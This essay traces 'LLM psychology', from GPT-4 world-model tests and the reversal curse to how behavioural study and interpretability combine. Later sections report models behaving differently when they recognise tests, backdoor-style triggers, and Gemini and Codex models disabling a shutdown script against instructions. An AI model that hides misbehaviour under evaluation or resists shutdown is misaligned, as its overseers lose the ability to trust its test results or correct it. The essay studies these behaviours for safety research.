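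The sequence's main demonstration of the approach was the parrot post, published in November 2023, four weeks before the account of the method. In a comment, Feuillade-Montixi described the post's experiments as a taste of what LLM psychology looks like. He wanted to show that GPT-4 has a world model, and he compared it with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in several tests.

He began with drawings in SVG, a format that describes a picture as code, for example by giving the position, size and color of a circle. GPT-4 could draw a dog and add black spots to it on request. It could also tell what a drawing showed from the code alone, which was more surprising because, as far as he knew, OpenAI had not trained that version on images. It recognized all of the roughly 15 simple objects he tried, including a car and a fountain pen. It had partial success with four drawings that were more complicated,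 and mistook an articulated lamp for a street light. GPT-4 had drawn the objects itself, and he edited the drawings by hand to make them less likely to match its training data. Drawings by other people would have been a better test, since GPT-4 might recognize its own way of drawing a lamp.

His second argument was that GPT-4 could combine ideas that had probably never appeared together in its training text. He asked it how big a gorilla would have to be to fling a car into space, and how many parrots it would take to make a sound audible from over 500 kilometers away. GPT-4 also did much of the arithmetic without a calculator, including a good estimate of the cube root of 3.11 million, which is about 146. He conceded that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 on many similar questions.

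The third argument concerned theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. In most tests of this ability, the subject predicts what a character will do next. Feuillade-Montixi instead gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which it had to explain what someone had already done. Only 5 of the 13 people he tried it on solved it. Peigné defends this design in the post, arguing that a model might understand people well enough to explain an action without being able to predict it. In the appendix, both GPT-4 and the older model passed a test with three layers of belief (what one person thinks another thinks, and so on), but only GPT-4 passed a test with four. On a test of judging emotions from photographs of eyes, GPT-4 with image input scored 25 out of 37, and Feuillade-Montixi scored 24.

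He thought the fourth argument was the strongest. GPT-4 could keep track of a physical scene as a story changed it. In one scenario, he asked where a tennis ball had ended up. In another, wind disrupted a day at the beach, and GPT-4 worked out the consequences without being asked. He tried each scenario at least 10 times, and GPT-4 succeeded every time. He wrote that he had not cherry-picked, but also that he had included only some of the most interesting scenarios.

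Samples this small can show that GPT-4 could do these things at least sometimes, but they are much weaker evidence of how reliably it did them. A model that recognized only 82 percent of simple drawings would still get 15 out of 15 about one time in 20, and one that handled a scenario 74 percent of the time would succeed in 10 out of 10 about as often. Repeated trials of one scenario have the same limitation as repeated runs of the bakery story. If 5 of 13 people solve a puzzle, the share of the wider population who would solve it could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 64 percent, even if the 13 were a random sample. On the eyes test, GPT-4's and Feuillade-Montixi's scores differ by about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, and a single person can't represent human ability anyway.

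### Whether GPT-4 was only a parrot

One reader objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data, which might well have included questions people had put to earlier models, perhaps with answers written by hand. Feuillade-Montixi agreed, but doubted that this explained the fourth argument, because he had made up the scenarios himself and had found no similar study, though he hadn't searched much. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have memorized his exact stories, but it could still have learned from similar ones. A better reply would have been to change one detail that reverses the correct answer, such as whether a cup has a lid when someone turns it over, and check whether GPT-4's answer changed too.

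Another reader thought no such evidence could settle whether models truly understand, because nobody agrees on what "truly understanding" means. The reader considered the replacement term, "world model", vague too, since even knowing that one token often follows another could count as a primitive world model. The reader wanted anyone who calls models parrots to name a criterion based on the model's structure or behavior, explain why human brains meet it and models don't, and say why it matters in practice.

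In reply to another comment, Feuillade-Montixi wrote that being a stochastic parrot is a matter of degree. He thought tired people also behave like parrots, and put GPT-4 at about 75 percent of the way from a parrot to a human. This was an impression from experience, and without a scale the number can't be right or wrong. He wanted someone to develop a measure, which he thought would be useful for governance.

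A third reader argued that the post didn't challenge the parrot idea, because the researchers who coined the phrase already knew that models could produce images and solve math problems. The reader thought GPT-4 was copying reasoning it had seen, and that the real test was whether it could handle a type of physics problem that nobody had written about. As a sign that it could not, the reader cited the reversal curse, a model's failure to infer "B is A" after training on "A is B".

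AI systems have since solved problems that people had tried and failed to solve. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value is always between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value has variance v, some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many variables there are. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

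In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which some mathematicians had built their whole research programs around. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. It was one of several such results that month. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, also discussed AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and of a central conjecture in algebraic complexity theory.

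The system can't have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had found one before. The result therefore refutes the claim that language models can solve only problems whose solutions people have already written down. The third reader also doubted that they can invent an entirely new type of reasoning, and the proof doesn't show that they can. PSI acknowledged that it builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. But human mathematicians build on earlier ideas too, so the force of this objection depends on how much novelty is required. Aaronson didn't know how much PSI's own software had contributed. The result also dates from 2026, so it can't show what GPT-4 was doing with the beach story in 2023.

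The proof also doesn't settle what should count as understanding. It is very strong evidence of understanding for someone who judges by results. Bender has argued that using language meaningfully depends on being answerable to other people for what one says, and no mathematical proof bears on that. Others think understanding requires a particular kind of internal process, and they would need evidence from inside the network.

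## How behavioral study and interpretability were meant to work together

Feuillade-Montixi wanted LLM psychology to work alongside interpretability. People who studied behavior would find a phenomenon and propose a cause, and interpretability researchers would look for that cause inside the network. In the preface, he cited research on human memory as a precedent. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed that people's memories are malleable and sometimes wrong. In 2005, the neuroscientists Yoko Okado and Craig Stark used what she had found to guide their search for what happens in the brain when this occurs.

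He thought discoveries in interpretability could also inform the study of behavior. Giacomo Rizzolatti's team reported mirror neurons in 1996, and psychologists later drew on them in research on emotion. But the most concrete proposal in the sequence starts with a behavior, the reversal curse, a failure that a reader had cited as a sign that GPT-4 was only a parrot.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a language model trained on a fact in one order often can't produce it in the other. Some of the facts were about invented celebrities, so the models couldn't have learned them earlier. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", a model may fail to output her name when asked who directed the film.

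Discussing the finding in the parrot post, Peigné pointed out that GPT-4 handles such relationships very well when the fact is in the prompt. He therefore thought the problem was how training stores facts, not the model's ability to handle the relationship. A network processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Peigné guessed that facts might sit in earlier layers and world modeling might happen in later ones, in which case the later layers couldn't go back and apply their model of relationships to the stored fact.

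Peigné suggested two ways to check where each ability is located in the network. With the logit lens, a researcher treats the internal state at a middle layer as if it were the final one and reads off which token the network would predict. With causal scrubbing, the researcher swaps internal values that a hypothesis implies are interchangeable and checks whether the behavior persists. Peigné reported no results from either method.

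Other researchers found most of the explanation in how developers train the models. In the same month as Peigné's guess, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) partly attributed the failure to the training objective. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, the trouble is that training runs only from left to right. For a sentence of the form "A is B", training therefore raises this sum:

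log p(A) + log p(is | A) + log p(B | A is)

The last term trains the network to produce B after A. Answering a question about B requires the probability of A given B, which is not in the sum. In principle, the probability of the whole sentence could be split in either order, and *The Factorization Curse* (2024) describes the reversal curse as a failure to learn more than one of these splits.

Two papers also give proofs for simplified models. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) covers a one-layer network, and in its experiments with deeper networks, the weights for the unseen direction were hardly trained. In the setting of *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), those weights end up at exactly zero, so the model gives the right name no higher probability than any other.

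Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested how to remove the problem. They first trained a network on 19,800 artificial facts in both orders and 200 more in one order only (A before B). Despite the many examples of reversible relations, the network scored close to 0 percent when asked for the 200 in reverse. They then changed the training so that a copy of each sentence with some words hidden came before the full sentence. The network now sometimes had to predict A after seeing B, and its accuracy rose to 99.5 percent. When they never hid A, accuracy fell to 0. With the invented celebrities, the same change in training produced 45 percent accuracy, and 0 if they never hid the name.

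These results count against Peigné's guess as a full explanation. The successful network also passes information through its layers in one direction, so one-way flow alone can't prevent a correct answer. His guess might still help explain why a network doesn't derive the reversed fact from the one it has stored. Coda-Forno and colleagues didn't test where world modeling takes place.

They did look inside the networks that had overcome the curse, and found that the internal state for a fact remained far from the state for its reverse. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize the step from a fact to its reverse. With the hidden-word training, the classifier couldn't distinguish that step from a jump to an unrelated fact. The network seems to have stored each fact twice, although the two entries could still be linked in a more complicated way.

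Someone who saw only the 99.5 percent score might well have concluded that the network held a single fact and could read it in both directions. Further behavioral tests could have cast doubt on this. For example, if a model has learned that femps are more dangerous than glons and can state this in either direction, a researcher could train it on the opposite claim about femps and then ask about glons. The answer should change if the model stores the fact once, but the old answer may survive if it stores each direction separately.

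Research on the reversal curse therefore only partly followed Feuillade-Montixi's plan. Researchers found the curse through behavior and later examined the models' internals, but the main explanation came from studying the training objective, which his division of labor between behavioral study and interpretability did not include. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) includes all three approaches. It adopts the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The training objective defines the problem, behavioral experiments can reveal the procedure, and interpretability can reveal the parts.

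Researchers can make surprising predictions from the training objective alone. A network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. Ku and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29. Both cases suggest that it is often quicker to start with training, whereas Feuillade-Montixi had planned to study its influence after working out a model's cognition.

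### Whether the parts explain the whole

In 2024 Feuillade-Montixi argued that interpretability researchers were neglecting emergence, meaning properties that appear only when many parts interact. A single water molecule, for example, doesn't flow or splash. Someone who knew everything about the molecule could simulate a glass of water, but would have to run the whole simulation to learn what the water does in a new situation. He had the impression that most interpretability researchers were betting that language models are different, and that understanding every circuit would mean understanding the model. He also complained that they concentrated on small, simple models. In his view, Anthropic's work on Claude 3 had mainly found concepts that humans already have, and none peculiar to Claude.

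He wanted researchers to study models at every level and combine the results. One of his ideas, "glitch interp", resembles the study of brain injuries, where neuroscientists learn what a region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. Researchers would find or cause glitches in a model and study what they reveal. He was 80 percent confident that emergence was important here, but thought there was a 40 percent chance he had used the word somewhat wrongly.

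The example of water supports the proposal better than the original wording suggests. Engineers predict how water moves through a pipe using quantities such as viscosity, which they can measure without knowing anything about molecules. If language models have equally simple regularities in their behavior, behavioral study is the natural way to find them. But not every system with emergent properties has such regularities, and nobody has shown that language models do.

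A commenter compared the question to medicine. Most drugs, as the commenter understood it, come from trial and error, but mRNA vaccines came from detailed knowledge of how cells work. If humanity had one attempt at curing a deadly new virus, the commenter would prefer to know what they were doing. Feuillade-Montixi agreed, but said he also wouldn't bet the future of humanity on a vaccine that nobody had thoroughly tested. He compared this to releasing software, which almost always goes badly unless the programmers first test it in a realistic copy of the environment where it will run.

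He was right that understanding doesn't remove the need for tests. However, unlike a virus in a trial, a capable model might behave differently because it is being tested.

### When a deceptive model behaves well

Shlegeris had faced this objection in 2022. He had proposed training models on inputs that tempt them to misbehave, and a reader replied that deception is so hard to deal with because a model's behavior doesn't reveal it.

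The objection is partly a matter of logic. Suppose a safe model and a deceptive one would respond identically to every test. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model in front of the researcher is the deceptive one:

P(deceptive | results) / P(safe | results) = [P(results | deceptive) / P(results | safe)] × [P(deceptive) / P(safe)]

Both models would produce the same results, so the first bracket equals 1 and the tests leave the researcher as suspicious as before. The deceptive model would do harm only if the two differed on some input, but nobody can try every input. If a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, the trigger is one of about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences. *The Limits of Black Box Evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any prediction about untested inputs needs assumptions that the tests don't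 supply.

One real example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to derive an internal pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The pattern might also have contained something related to misbehavior, which would have inflated the figure, but Google DeepMind's researchers didn't think so. The results of behavioral tests alone had been badly misleading, and a fairly crude change to the model's internals partly corrected them.

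*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers should not rely on interpretability to detect deception. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the tools for separating them make errors, so a researcher who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one. Nobody knows what share of a model they would have to understand to rule one out.

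To get around this, one commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations reached only about 20 to 50 percent, even for tiny parts of a model. Nanda thought that parts that each looked harmless might still do something unexpected together, which is close to Feuillade-Montixi's point about emergence.

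A commenter with experience in neuroscience questioned the comparison with neuroscience behind this division of labor. The commenter thought many interpretability researchers assume that neuroscience would be solved if scientists could record and alter any neuron. The commenter believed that neuroscience's deepest problems would remain even then, and that interpretability researchers could learn more from the field's failures than from its successes.

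Nanda recommended using a range of imperfect methods, several of them behavioral. Researchers could question many copies of a model that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies. They could also edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested. This is a controlled variation of the factor that makes ordinary tests misleading, but it works only if the written reasoning guides what the model does. Nanda acknowledged that written reasoning may not reflect the model's true reasoning, but thought that a model probably has to write down its intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability.

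In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) still considered methods that use a model's internals more promising. But these methods are also hard to test, because checking a deception detector requires examples that researchers already know to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that labeling such examples means making claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Determining whether those claims are true is difficult at best, and for current models there may be no determinate answer. The objection to Shlegeris therefore rules out proving a model safe from its behavior, which interpretability can't do either, but it is a much weaker argument against using behavior as one source of evidence.

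### Interpretability researchers turn to behavior

Daniel Tan had lost confidence in mechanistic interpretability by December 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) that he wanted to know about models' goals and beliefs, and that years of work on circuits had revealed little about either. He had looked for the circuits behind refusals in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and found little of interest. Experiments such as those on the reversal curse impressed him much more. He called the new approach "prosaic interpretability" and described it as a way of understanding model internals from observation, without a prior theory of how networks work.

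A commenter named Rudolf objected that most of this research had nothing to do with internals. He said the researchers mostly found general statements about how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, or trained a modified model and observed it, and only occasionally speculated about the structure inside. He argued that if a general statement about behavior holds, researchers can skip the internals, as psychologists and economists often do. He suggested "LLM behavioural science" or "model psychology" as a better name, though he didn't much like either.

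Tan conceded that "model internals" had been a misnomer and said he wanted to understand how outputs depend on inputs. He kept the word "interpretability" because he thought the goals were the same. The disagreement was substantive because Rudolf's test clearly separates claims about behavior, which can be true whatever the mechanism turns out to be, from claims about internals. By that test, Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis's work included both. Their methods were behavioral, but they wanted to infer hidden variables, which meant making claims about what happens inside the model.

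Tan's post doesn't mention their sequence. Another commenter brought it up while listing possible names for the new area, and thought "LLM psychology" covered only one aspect of the area. The commenter also regretted that people making unscientific claims on Twitter, for instance about language models as spiritual entities, had adopted the name too. Feuillade-Montixi himself now calls his approach "Model Ethology" on his forum profile.

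Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move in December 2025. Disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, the team now aimed at practical problems, using whichever method was simplest. It no longer assumed that work on internals was inherently more rigorous than work on behavior.

In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems when it was told that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a statement that shutdown took absolute priority, and from then on the model always complied. This is almost exactly the controlled variation that Feuillade-Montixi and Dupuis had described, and it tested an explanation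 without access to the model's internals. But the explanation doesn't cover every model, since another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the added statement.

The team was warier of open-ended exploration than the LessWrong authors. It aimed to limit such work to about two weeks, after which the researchers should make a testable prediction. This limit is a sensible guard against pet theories, but it could also end good work too early. Lu and colleagues spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they made their finding about the Assistant.

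Google DeepMind's researchers list "model psychology" as a promising area to explore, by which they mean asking whether models have goals, beliefs and intentions. They thank Shlegeris for influencing their thinking but don't credit the 2023 sequence. Feuillade-Montixi believed the term had come from Shlegeris, so both groups may have got it from him.

The philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede reached a similar position in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), which cites none of the 2023 posts. They model their argument on a 2017 paper in which John Krakauer and colleagues told neuroscientists that they couldn't understand the brain from its circuits alone. Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists.

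Friedman and Duede apply this to the search for beliefs inside language models. Researchers typically train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, to tell whether the model is processing a true or a false sentence. If it succeeds, they may conclude that the model represents truth and perhaps has beliefs. But the model may accept a sentence without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for a trial. Belief should follow the evidence, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. A probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance if it finds the same internal pattern in both, so researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the model does.

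This is a strong argument for deciding what a belief would do before looking for one inside a network, but it doesn't show that studying behavior is enough. Friedman and Duede want tests that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false, but a model that recognizes such a test could pass it even if the hypothesis were false. They acknowledge that models may act strategically when they detect that they are being observed, and leave open how to design experiments that account for this.
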